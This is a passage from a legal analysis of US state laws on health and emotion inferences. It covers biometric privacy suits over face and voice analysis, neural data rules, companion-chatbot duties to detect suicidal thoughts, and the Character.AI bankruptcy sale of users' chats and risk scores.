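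New rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, although businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about hiring, housing, credit or health care. The business must give notice beforehand, offer a way to opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the software reached its result. A candidate is entitled to notice and an explanation if the employer uses only the nervousness score to decide who gets a second interview, but not if a recruiter who understands the score actually makes the decision. Advertising does not count as a significant decision, so these duties do not apply to the shop's coupons.

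A separate part of the rules requires a business to conduct a risk assessment when it systematically observes workers or applicants and uses software to infer their health, abilities, reliability or behaviour. This requirement can apply even if the software makes no decision, so it probably covers the call-centre worker. California thus regulates inferences about workers that Washington's act does not cover.

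| State | When the law protects a health inference | Main restriction | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | When a company links it to a consumer's health status | Consent or necessity before inferring | Attorney General, injured consumers |
| Nevada | When a company uses it to identify health status | Consent or necessity | Attorney General |
| Connecticut | When a company uses it to identify a condition or diagnosis | Consent | Attorney General |
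| Colorado | When a company uses it to indicate a condition or diagnosis | Consent, with a narrow exception | Attorney General, district attorneys |
| California | When it forms part of a profile, with extra rights for health | Access, and limits on request | Attorney General, privacy agency |

### New York's second attempt

New York's legislature passed a health information privacy bill in January 2025 that expressly covered inferences about physical or mental health. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. In her veto memo, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*, she called the bill's definitions and scope broad and warned of "significant uncertainty about the information subject to regulation". A coalition of businesses had made the same complaint, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026). The bill would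 also have protected anyone physically present in the state, but many companies don't collect the location data needed to tell who is there, according to Inside Privacy.

Senator Liz Krueger introduced a narrower version in February 2026. It exempts public agencies and more of the data that other laws already govern, but still protects data collected while someone is in New York, and it sets fines of up to $15,000 (New York Focus, *Lawmakers Take Another Crack at Protecting New Yorkers’ Health Data*, 2026). The bill passed in June, by 48 votes to 13 in the Senate and 96 to 45 in the Assembly (O'Donnell & Associates, *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary*, 2026). In early December, the New York Civil Liberties Union was still asking Governor Hochul to sign it on the campaign page *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*, which suggests she had not yet decided.

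### Neural data

Some states protect data from the brain and nerves regardless of what anyone infers from it. Colorado added neural data to its privacy act in 2024, and California's equivalent took effect in January 2025. Both define neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system. Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* advises companies on a group of new state laws.

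California's definition of neural data excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". If a meditation company's headband reads electrical activity in the brain and estimates that the wearer is stressed, the readings are sensitive personal information. The estimate probably is too, because the legislature would have had little reason to exclude inferences from other sources if no inference could count as neural data. If the company instead drew that conclusion from the wearer's typing or tone of voice, the conclusion would not be neural data. It would still be personal information if it went into a profile, but it would be sensitive only if it also concerned the wearer's health or fell into another listed category.

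A smartwatch is harder to classify. Nerves help control the heart, but a pulse sensor measures the heart rather than the nerves, so a stress score based on pulse probably falls outside the definition. A wristband that detects the electrical signals by which nerves control the hand muscles is more likely to fall within it. Connecticut avoids some of these questions by covering only the central nervous system.

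Colorado's law has a larger gap because it treats neural data as sensitive under the category of "biological data", which includes only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. The headband company isn't trying to identify its customer, so the neural data provision may not cover its readings, just as the GDPR's rule on biometric data usually doesn't cover emotion software.

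There is a case for singling out the sensor, because people have even less control over their brain activity than over their voices, and a rule about a type of device is easy to apply. But an employer who learns that a worker is close to burnout can do the same harm whether the information came from a brain-sensing headband or from six months of emails, and emails are currently by far the more likely source.

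### Healthline and the limits of private lawsuits

California's settlement with Healthline Media, which publishes health articles online, shows how a regulator can act on a health inference without deciding whether it is health data. Healthline passed the titles of articles people read to advertising companies, which could add them to their profiles of the reader. The titles, together with online identifiers, supported the inference that a reader had the condition in a title such as "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know", according to Inside Privacy.

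In its case against Healthline, the Attorney General relied on the CCPA and California's Unfair Competition Law. Part of the case concerned broken opt-outs. The National Law Review reports that after a visitor had opted out in three different ways, the site still placed 118 cookies and 82 pixels or other tags from advertising companies. The case also concerned purpose limitation, which the CCPA imposes much as the GDPR does. Greenberg Traurig explains that Healthline's privacy policy had never mentioned sharing article titles, and that an average reader would not expect it.

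Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million and to stop sharing article titles that suggest a diagnosis. PPC Land calls the sharing ban novel. Goodwin (2025) dates the final settlement to 28 July 2025. As with BetterHelp, the ban covers sharing but does not stop Healthline from inferring for its own purposes which readers have HIV.

*Failure to Honor Consumer Opt-Out Requests Marks Largest-Ever California Privacy Protection Act* (Marmor and Shively, 2025) points out that the complaint called the article titles "highly intimate" but avoided saying whether they were "sensitive personal information". Purpose limitation made it unnecessary to say, just as it had helped the Hungarian authority in its case against Budapest Bank. Relying on purpose limitation also avoided the problem that led to HHS's defeat in Texas, because sharing an article's title can breach the reader's expectations regardless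 of why she read it.

In January 2026 California's privacy agency fined Datamasters, a Texas data broker, $45,000 and ordered it to stop selling Californians' personal information. The company had traded in lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, but the agency fined it for failing to register as a data broker, so it did not have to show who had inferred the conditions or from what. Regulators' 2026 complaint against the telehealth company Hims & Hers also relies on an older legal theory, deceptive practices, according to Law360's *Hims & Hers Suit Spotlights Health Data-Sharing Privacy Risks*.

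Individuals who sue over health websites have a harder task, because federal courts require a concrete injury. In February 2026 a judge in San Diego dismissed a case about trackers on Verywell Health, a site much like Healthline, because the reader who sued had not shown one (Bloomberg Law's *People Inc. Beats Wiretapping Suit Over Google Data Disclosure* (2026)). In August another California federal court dismissed a suit over more than 150 trackers on a health insurer's website. Baker Donelson (2026) reads that ruling as requiring plaintiffs to show that the trackers captured something "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private". The outcome therefore depends again on what the data reveal, even when the legal claim is about recording.

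### Maxwell v. Amazon

Of the five states, only Washington lets individuals sue over any violation of its consumer health rules. They sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which offers actual damages, lawyers' fees and sometimes triple damages, according to Proskauer (2025). But a plaintiff must show an injury to her business or property, and distress alone does not qualify. The customer in the shop would struggle to show that she lost money because of a coupon.

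Cassaundra Maxwell brought the first such suit on 10 February 2025, against Amazon. She alleges that its advertising software, which developers build into apps such as the Weather Channel and OfferUp, secretly collected users' locations and sent them to Amazon (Keller Rohrback's *Amazon SDK Consumer Data Collection Litigation*). She argues that locations can reveal health, for example through visits to a cancer clinic or a gym (Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act*, 2025). Amazon denies the allegations and told News From The States that it prohibits app publishers from sending it precise locations and discards any that arrive by accident.

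Maxwell relies on the definition's example of precise location that "could reasonably indicate" an attempt to get health services or supplies. That example does not require Amazon to have inferred anything, so the case is not mainly a test of the inference clause. The clinic fits that wording much better than the gym. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) also identifies the need to prove injury as an obstacle.

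Her lawyers have not reported a ruling on her claims, and neither has Law360's *In re Amazon Ads SDK Litigation*, which appears to cover a combined case before the same judge. Companies therefore have little guidance from courts on what the Act means.

Fewer lawsuits have been filed than expected, and the state has taken little public action. *Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Attorney General Nick Brown said in October 2026 that the law was still relatively new and that his office preferred to resolve problems out of court where it could. He added that more cases may come as the law matures. The clearest statement on how the Act treats inferences, that a shop's pregnancy score is protected, comes from a page of frequently asked questions.

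## Biometric identifiers and the emotions read from them

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, lets people sue for a fixed sum without proving a financial loss. It has led to far more lawsuits than Washington's health data act. Several BIPA suits concern software that reads emotions from faces or analyses voices.

Like the state rules on neural data, Illinois's BIPA regulates a measurement regardless of what anyone infers from it. The act's definitions, in *740 ILCS 14/10*, limit biometric identifiers to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Biometric information is any information based on one of these identifiers that a company uses to identify an individual.

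An emotion score is neither a biometric identifier nor biometric information under BIPA. A nervousness score of 0.8 is not on the list of identifiers, and although software may calculate it from a scan of face geometry, nobody uses it to identify the candidate. The scan itself may well be an identifier, though. BIPA can therefore penalise a company for scanning a face without permission but leave it free to draw any conclusion from the scan.

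Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), before a company collects a biometric identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying identifiers, and it may not sell them. An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. If a call-centre worker signs and the company follows the other rules, the worker has no claim under BIPA over scores that rate how angry they sound.

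The act does not cover the shop, which uses purchase records, or the chat, which uses typed text.

### Brainshark and HireVue

Brainshark, a Massachusetts company, sold software for coaching salespeople. In 2020 and 2021, Lori Wilk recorded sales presentations at her Illinois employer's request and uploaded them to Brainshark. According to her complaint, *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc* (2021), the software looked for eight emotions in every second of video and reported how often each occurred, for example 95 per cent happiness, 2 per cent sadness and 3 per cent contempt. Brainshark shared its analysis with her employer. Wilk alleged that the company had neither told her it would scan her face nor obtained her written consent.

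In *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc.* (2022), Brainshark argued that it had collected only videos, which are comparable to photographs, and that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes photographs. Judge John Robert Blakey of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the case. He held that scanning a video for facial features produces a biometric identifier, and that it does not matter how a company obtains the scan. He also rejected an argument that the act violates freedom of speech.

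He read the exclusion as covering only photographs used for scientific testing and a few similar purposes. This part of his reasoning is weak, because in the statute the words about scientific testing come after "human biological samples" and most naturally describe those. His conclusion doesn't depend on this reading, because a scan of the face in a photograph is not a photograph.

A related suit targeted Microsoft, whose cloud services Brainshark's software allegedly used. A federal court in Illinois dismissed part of it, according to Proskauer.

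The case against HireVue, which sells video interview software, is closer to the interview example. Six job applicants alleged that HireVue drew "thousands of data points" from each recording to assess their cognitive ability, personality, emotional intelligence and social aptitude. According to their original complaint, *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc*, HireVue had said that facial expressions could make up 29 per cent of a candidate's employability score. HireVue announced in January 2021, before the suit, that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*).

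In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected HireVue's argument that its alleged face scans were not biometric identifiers under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The act lists face geometry, and Judge Jeremy Daniel wrote that, at that stage, the applicants needed only to allege that HireVue had collected it. He also held that a separate Illinois law on AI video interviews does not displace BIPA. He dismissed only the claim that HireVue had unlawfully profited from biometric data, because its customers had paid for software and not for the data.

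A former HireVue executive had stated that only one of the six applicants went through the AI assessment. The judge had to ignore this when deciding whether they had a valid claim, because a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true. He refused to dismiss an amended complaint in late 2025, but the three applicants then suing dropped the case on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026), so no court established what HireVue's software measured. The rulings on Brainshark and HireVue held neither company liable and imposed no sanction.

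### Whether a scan must be able to identify someone

Emotion software can work without identifying the person whose face it measures. It could track how the eyebrows and mouth move and keep no data that would distinguish one person from another. Whether BIPA covers such software depends on whether a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying somebody. The GDPR's and the AI Act's definitions of biometric data differ on the same point.

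In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a biometric identifier under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act must be able to identify a person. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. To suggest names for the people in a photograph, Facebook cropped and aligned each face and converted it into a "face signature", a string of numbers. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had enabled face recognition, then immediately deleted it.

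The lower court had ruled for Meta because it thought getting consent from strangers would be impossible. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reason, since BIPA protects any "person" as well as customers, but it still ruled for Meta. It concluded that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, because that is the ordinary meaning of "identifier", every item on the act's list is unique to a person, and related definitions in the act also refer to identification. Meta had submitted evidence that nobody could identify a non-user from a face signature, and Zellmer had not rebutted it.

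Zellmer pointed out that the signatures could predict a person's age and gender. The court answered that gender only narrows the search to about half the population, and that adding age still identifies nobody. The software had also wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. By the same reasoning, face data does not become an identifier just because someone can infer nervousness from it, however sensitive that inference is.

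The argument for the broader reading is that the legislature defined biometric identifiers with a list that includes scans of face geometry. It also put an identification requirement in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of biometric identifier, possibly on purpose. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, a federal court in southern Illinois held that plaintiffs need not allege that the company used their data for identification, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. That is compatible with *Zellmer*, where the test was whether the data could identify someone, not whether the company used them to do so.

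The Ninth Circuit has the better textual argument, because it would be odd to call something an identifier if it cannot identify anyone. But its ruling does not bind federal courts in Illinois, and the Illinois Supreme Court has the final say on what the act means.

The conflict with the Illinois rulings is also smaller than it looks, because those cases were at an earlier stage. Zellmer lost after both sides had exchanged evidence, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California emphasised in a later case, while Brainshark and HireVue sought dismissal before then. A candidate can therefore survive a motion to dismiss by alleging that software scanned her face geometry, and still lose once engineers have explained what the resulting numbers can be used for.

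Early rulings vary. The law firm Duane Morris (2024) notes that courts have ruled differently in cases about software that lets shoppers try on make-up virtually. In March 2025 a judge allowed a trucker's claim over face scans by a driver-monitoring system to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System* (2025).

### The interview and the call

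If the interview software maps the candidate's face in enough detail to recognise her in another video, BIPA probably covers the map even if the vendor never uses it to recognise her. If the software records only how often she blinks or presses her lips together, the vendor has a good defence under *Zellmer*. Under the broader reading, the vendor would probably need a written release in both cases, since tracking those movements usually involves measuring the geometry of the face.

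The vendor also knows the candidate's name, which may help her. In a case about face filters in Meta's Messenger apps, an Illinois federal judge found it plausible that Meta could match scans to users, because it linked names and face geometries during account setup (Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*). The judge was generous to the plaintiffs, because a name on a file identifies a person whatever the file contains and is therefore weak evidence that the measurements themselves could identify her.

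For a recorded call, the question is when the recording becomes a voiceprint. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* describes a voiceprint as the product of analysing characteristics such as pitch, tone and cadence to distinguish a speaker. Software that detects anger measures many of the same characteristics for a different purpose.

In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a woman who used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger alleged that Meta had collected her voiceprint. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta without a trial because there was evidence that it could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. She declined to specify when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In June, Meta asked for permission to appeal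 immediately on whether the technical ability to convert a recording into identifying data is enough (MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)).

Under Judge Illston's reasoning, both the caller and the worker have an arguable claim, even if the software keeps only the anger scores. The worker's claim is stronger because the employer has many hours of recordings under the worker's name. If Meta's argument prevails, the caller and the worker would probably have to show that the company had actually extracted voiceprints, as a bank might to check callers' identities.

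BIPA does not apply to financial institutions that are subject to the main federal financial privacy law, so a bank may be exempt, but its suppliers cannot count on the same exemption. According to Biometric Update, a suit over the voices of people who called the financial company John Hancock continued against Amazon Web Services, which provided call-centre services, after John Hancock was no longer a defendant.

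### Meeting assistants and sentiment detection

Recent suits against AI meeting assistants mostly concern recording people or identifying who is speaking. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), Katelin Cruz alleges that another participant in an online meeting switched on the Fireflies assistant, which analysed her voice to attribute statements to her in the transcript. She had no Fireflies account and had not signed a release. Rating her mood as well would not have strengthened her BIPA claim.

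By August 2026 no court had ruled on the merits of her case or of similar suits against Otter.ai and Granola, which rely largely on wiretap laws (Barnes & Thornburg, *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem*, 2026).

Wiretap law has also been used to challenge emotion analysis itself. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a ruling on software from Invoca, a company that analyses phone calls. The court held that undisclosed "sentiment detection" by an outside company, together with other analysis of the conversation, was enough to support an eavesdropping claim under the California act that Flo's users relied on. Like their claim, this one depends on an outside party listening in.

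### What a violation costs

BIPA provides for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that each scan was a separate violation, so an employee who clocked in with a fingerprint could accumulate thousands of them. The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. Repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to cases already pending when it passed (Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*).

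Suppose a vendor interviews 10,000 candidates without obtaining releases. Each candidate records five answers, and the software makes a covered face scan in each answer.

| Method of counting | Violations | Total if negligent | Total if reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per scan, before the amendment | 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million |
| Per person, since the amendment | 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million |

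If the vendor also extracted voiceprints, the candidates could argue that these are a second identifier, which would double the totals. They might also try to count breaches of different duties separately, as Cruz does by claiming damages for both the missing consent and the missing retention policy.

The totals are still large when a product has many users. In 2025 an Illinois federal judge allowed 1.2 million users of Amazon's Alexa to sue as a group over voice data, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). At $1,000 each, they could claim $1.2 billion.

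The inference does not affect these sums. A candidate who lost the job because the software wrongly scored her as nervous would be entitled to the same fixed amount as one who was hired. If the vendor had inferred nervousness from a written transcript instead, neither candidate would receive anything under BIPA.

### Patients

BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. If a hospital's software scans video of a patient's face to estimate whether she is depressed, BIPA does not cover the scan, but HIPAA normally protects both the scan and the estimate.

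The exclusion for patients does not expressly require HIPAA to apply, so a face scan of a patient could fall outside both laws if a cash-only therapist is not covered by HIPAA. A wellness app that scanned a customer's face at home would probably need her written release if the scan could identify her.

### Texas and Washington

Texas has a biometric statute with nearly the same list of identifiers, but it does not require written consent, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under the statute (Loevy & Loevy, *Meta BIPA Complaint*, 2026). Since January 2026 the statute has exempted much of the work of developing and offering AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual, so it probably does not cover most emotion software. Washington's narrower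 2017 biometric statute covers only data that a company uses to identify a specific individual, and it excludes video and audio recordings and any data generated from them. It covers neither the interview nor the call, although Washington's later health data act may protect the caller's recording.

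## Laws that require or forbid AI to detect mental states

A few recent American laws regulate what AI may or must infer about a person's mental state, whereas biometric statutes regulate measurements and leave companies free to draw conclusions from them. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so their software has to detect such thoughts. Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI detect a client's mental state.

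### The duty to notice

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service.

An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must publish details of it. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. No operator can comply without detecting such expressions, though this clause doesn't mention detection. Another clause requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

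From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued, without including personal information. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final text, operators count only referrals, so one that detects suicidal intent but doesn't issue a referral won't have to include that case.

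New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, is more explicit. *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from providing an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts that a user expresses. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. Under the New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the bill gives individuals no right to sue.

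*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that forgets each conversation, even if its users are distressed. Its definition of "emotional recognition algorithms" includes software that analyses text, whereas the European Commission reads the AI Act's emotion rules as excluding text. New York uses the term only to help define a companion, so the law places no separate restriction on emotion recognition software.

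It is less clear whether these laws cover general assistants. A California Legislature analysis contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. But SB 243's definition depends on what a system can do, so a general chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them about loneliness might meet it. New York excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

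Both states' duties depend on what the user "expresses". A user who only asks who would look after their dog may not have expressed suicidal thoughts, even if a classifier correctly infers them. The operator may then have no legal duty to respond to that inference.

Several states' chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). The New York State Legislature has also considered a bill to ban companion features that it regards as unsafe for minors.

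### Therapists in Illinois and chatbots in Utah

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, bars licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The ban covers psychologists, social workers and counsellors, among others, but not physicians, so psychiatrists may use such software. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

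Unlike the AI Act's workplace ban, the Illinois clause has no medical exception and is not limited to biometric data, so it applies to a client's emails as well as her voice.

The same act lets therapists use AI to prepare notes and to track clients' progress in anonymised data. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing. The line between note-taking and detection is hard to draw. Software that only writes down a client's words "I feel hopeless" hasn't detected her mental state, but it probably has if it adds that she "appeared depressed".

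The clause does not bind a chatbot operator that isn't a licensed professional. Such a company may not offer AI therapy to the public, because a licensed professional has to conduct therapy, but it may look for signs of suicidal intent and display a hotline number. A company with no clinical training may therefore run a suicide classifier on a person's chats, even though that person's counsellor in Chicago may not run it on their messages.

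Utah allows mental-health chatbots but restricts what their suppliers may do with users' information. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Suppliers may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, with some exceptions for the health information. They may share it with a health care provider if the user consents, with the user's health plan if the user requests it, and with contractors needed to run the chatbot. When a supplier shares it with a contractor, both must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if HIPAA applied to them.

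The supplier also may not use what a user types to decide which products to advertise or how to present an advertisement. It may advertise the chatbot itself, and the chatbot may recommend a therapist. The state can fine the supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

Utah defines health information as anything that relates to a person's physical or mental health, whatever its source, so a classifier's label is covered if it identifies the user. The advertising rule mentions only the user's "input". Choosing advertisements by a label such as "suicidal" still uses the messages that produced it, so a court would probably reject a supplier's argument that the label is its own output and therefore outside the rule.

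### What happens to the label in the chat

Suppose the chatbot in the chat example meets both companion definitions and its classifier labels a user's messages as showing suicidal intent. The statutes leave mostly unclear what the operator may do with that label after displaying a hotline number.

| Question | California | New York | Utah, for mental-health chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the operator look for suicidal thoughts? | Yes, in effect | Yes | No |
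| How long may it keep the label? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who may see the label? | Silent, except that the annual report may not identify users | Silent | Few outsiders |
| May it use the label for advertising? | Silent | Silent | Almost never |
| May it tell the police or parents? | Silent | Silent | No exception allows it |

California's law does not require operators to keep a record about any particular person. An operator could display a crisis line's number, add one to its count of referrals and immediately delete the label. But operators have a reason to log who received a referral, because the log would be their best defence if a family sued. In New York, the same log would be evidence that the operator made reasonable efforts.

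The California and New York laws don't mention emergencies, so they don't stop a supplier from passing the label to the police or a parent. Utah's law doesn't mention emergencies either, but it bars suppliers from sharing the label with "any third party" outside the listed exceptions, so a supplier there may not share it even to save a life.

Other laws provide some of the missing protection. SB 243 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so it does not excuse an operator from Washington's consent rules, which protect a label about a user's mental health. Section 5 of the FTC Act would also forbid the operator from selling the label after promising to keep it private. But a user in New York whose operator made no such promise has much weaker protection.

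### What providers disclose

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It made the estimate by defining such conversations and measuring how common they were in ChatGPT's traffic. It also described changes to ChatGPT that it had made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts.

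The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this came to roughly 1.2 million people a week, based on about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent signs of emotional dependence. It cautioned that the figures were rough and that the groups overlapped.

The 0.15 per cent figure is the share of users whose words fitted a definition, and some of them may have been writing fiction or testing the chatbot. It excludes people who only hinted at their plans. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users would produce about 800,000 false flags a week.

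California's reports will eventually supply more figures, but they won't be comparable. They will count referrals, and one person may receive ten.

OpenAI has disclosed more about how it uses such inferences than about how long it keeps them. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it considered more consistent at applying safety guidelines, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also planned to let users name trusted contacts, and to notify parents with linked accounts if it detected acute distress in their teenager. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but that it might refer threats against other people.

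In the same post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company was adjusting the thresholds and looking for ways to recognise danger when a user expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

OpenAI has since introduced "safety summaries", which carry context from earlier conversations into later ones. It says psychiatrists and psychologists advised it on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider the earlier context. The summaries could help a user who mentions pills on Monday and says goodbye on Thursday. They also extend detection beyond a single conversation. How long the model considers a summary is separate from when the company deletes it.

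### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users' conversations were among the assets for sale. They include chats about suicidal thoughts, some with "therapist" characters, and the company had also given risk scores to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

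Many users had reason to expect confidentiality. In a test by two consumer groups, a therapist character promised that everything would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office found similar assurances and called the written privacy policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). The office asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale. North Carolina's attorney general says the court ordered one (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

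On 16 November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed a contract to buy the platform for $10 million. The contract called for a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after the sale.

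A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General warned that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data. Character.AI's policy had stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The coalition wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

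The same buyer won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that it would not transfer under-18s' accounts and data. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

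Continuity is a fair reason to transfer chat histories, since many users would be upset to lose them. It doesn't justify transferring the risk scores, which users don't need to resume a conversation and which the announcement doesn't mention. If the buyer wants to protect people in danger, it could run its own classifier on new messages. The exclusion for minors is valuable, though it may not protect a 15-year-old who registered as an adult.

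Neither SB 243 nor New York's AI companion law mentions the sale of an operator. Washington's health data act normally requires a signed authorisation before a company sells health data, but it makes an exception for bankruptcies in which the buyer takes control of the company's assets and follows the act. The privacy of a suicide-risk score could therefore depend heavily on the conditions a bankruptcy judge attaches to a sale.

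### Whether detection should be compulsory

The main argument for requiring chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts is that a user whom the chatbot ignores may die, while showing someone a hotline number by mistake wastes only a few seconds. A legal duty also covers companies that would not otherwise pay for a classifier, and companion chatbots encourage the intimacy in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. Supporters of SB 243 included the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

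Opponents can object that the duty subjects everyone to monitoring to help very few. By OpenAI's figure, software would have to check 10,000 users to find 15 with explicit signs. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. The added intrusion comes from storing conclusions about users, as Character.AI did with its risk scores.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it is looking for suicidal thoughts. A hotline number is unlikely to frighten many of them, but a police visit or a message to a parent might. Users can't judge that risk from California's or New York's law, since both leave the operator to decide whether to contact police or a parent.

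An operator can be sued for failing to refer a user to a hotline but faces no penalty under SB 243 for referring too many, so it has good reason to set a low threshold for referral. Somebody who gets a hotline number for discussing a sad novel may learn to ignore it. Regulators could look for excessive referrals in the annual reports, but a total would not show how many referrals were needed.

Illinois's caution is easier to defend for treatment decisions than for detecting emergencies. A therapist who trusts a mistaken emotion score could misjudge a client, and research has found that software matches people's own accounts of their feelings poorly. But a therapist can also ask the client whether the software is right, which makes therapy one of the safer places to use it. A rule could address the same danger by letting software alert the therapist but requiring the therapist to speak to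 the client before acting.

There is a good case for requiring a referral despite these objections, but they are reasons to limit the operator's freedom to keep and reuse the label. Legislators could add Utah's bans on sale and targeted advertising to California's and New York's laws without making detection less effective, provided they also wrote the emergency exception that Utah left out.

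## The argument that rules about raw inputs fail

Several of the laws described so far protect a raw input but not the conclusions drawn from it. Illinois's biometric act covers a scan of a candidate's face but not the nervousness score that software derives from it. Grant (2026), in *Your Digital Doppelgänger*, traces this pattern to an assumption that information starts with a person and moves outwards, so the law focuses mainly on who shared, collected or revealed it. Inferences do not fit this assumption because they start with someone other than the person they describe.

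The full case against input rules has four premises:

1. Software can infer sensitive facts from data that look harmless.
2. A list of protected inputs must therefore either miss those data or grow to cover nearly all data.
3. The wrong lies in what someone concludes about a person and what they do with the conclusion.
4. People cannot foresee the inferences, so their consent to collection does not cover them.

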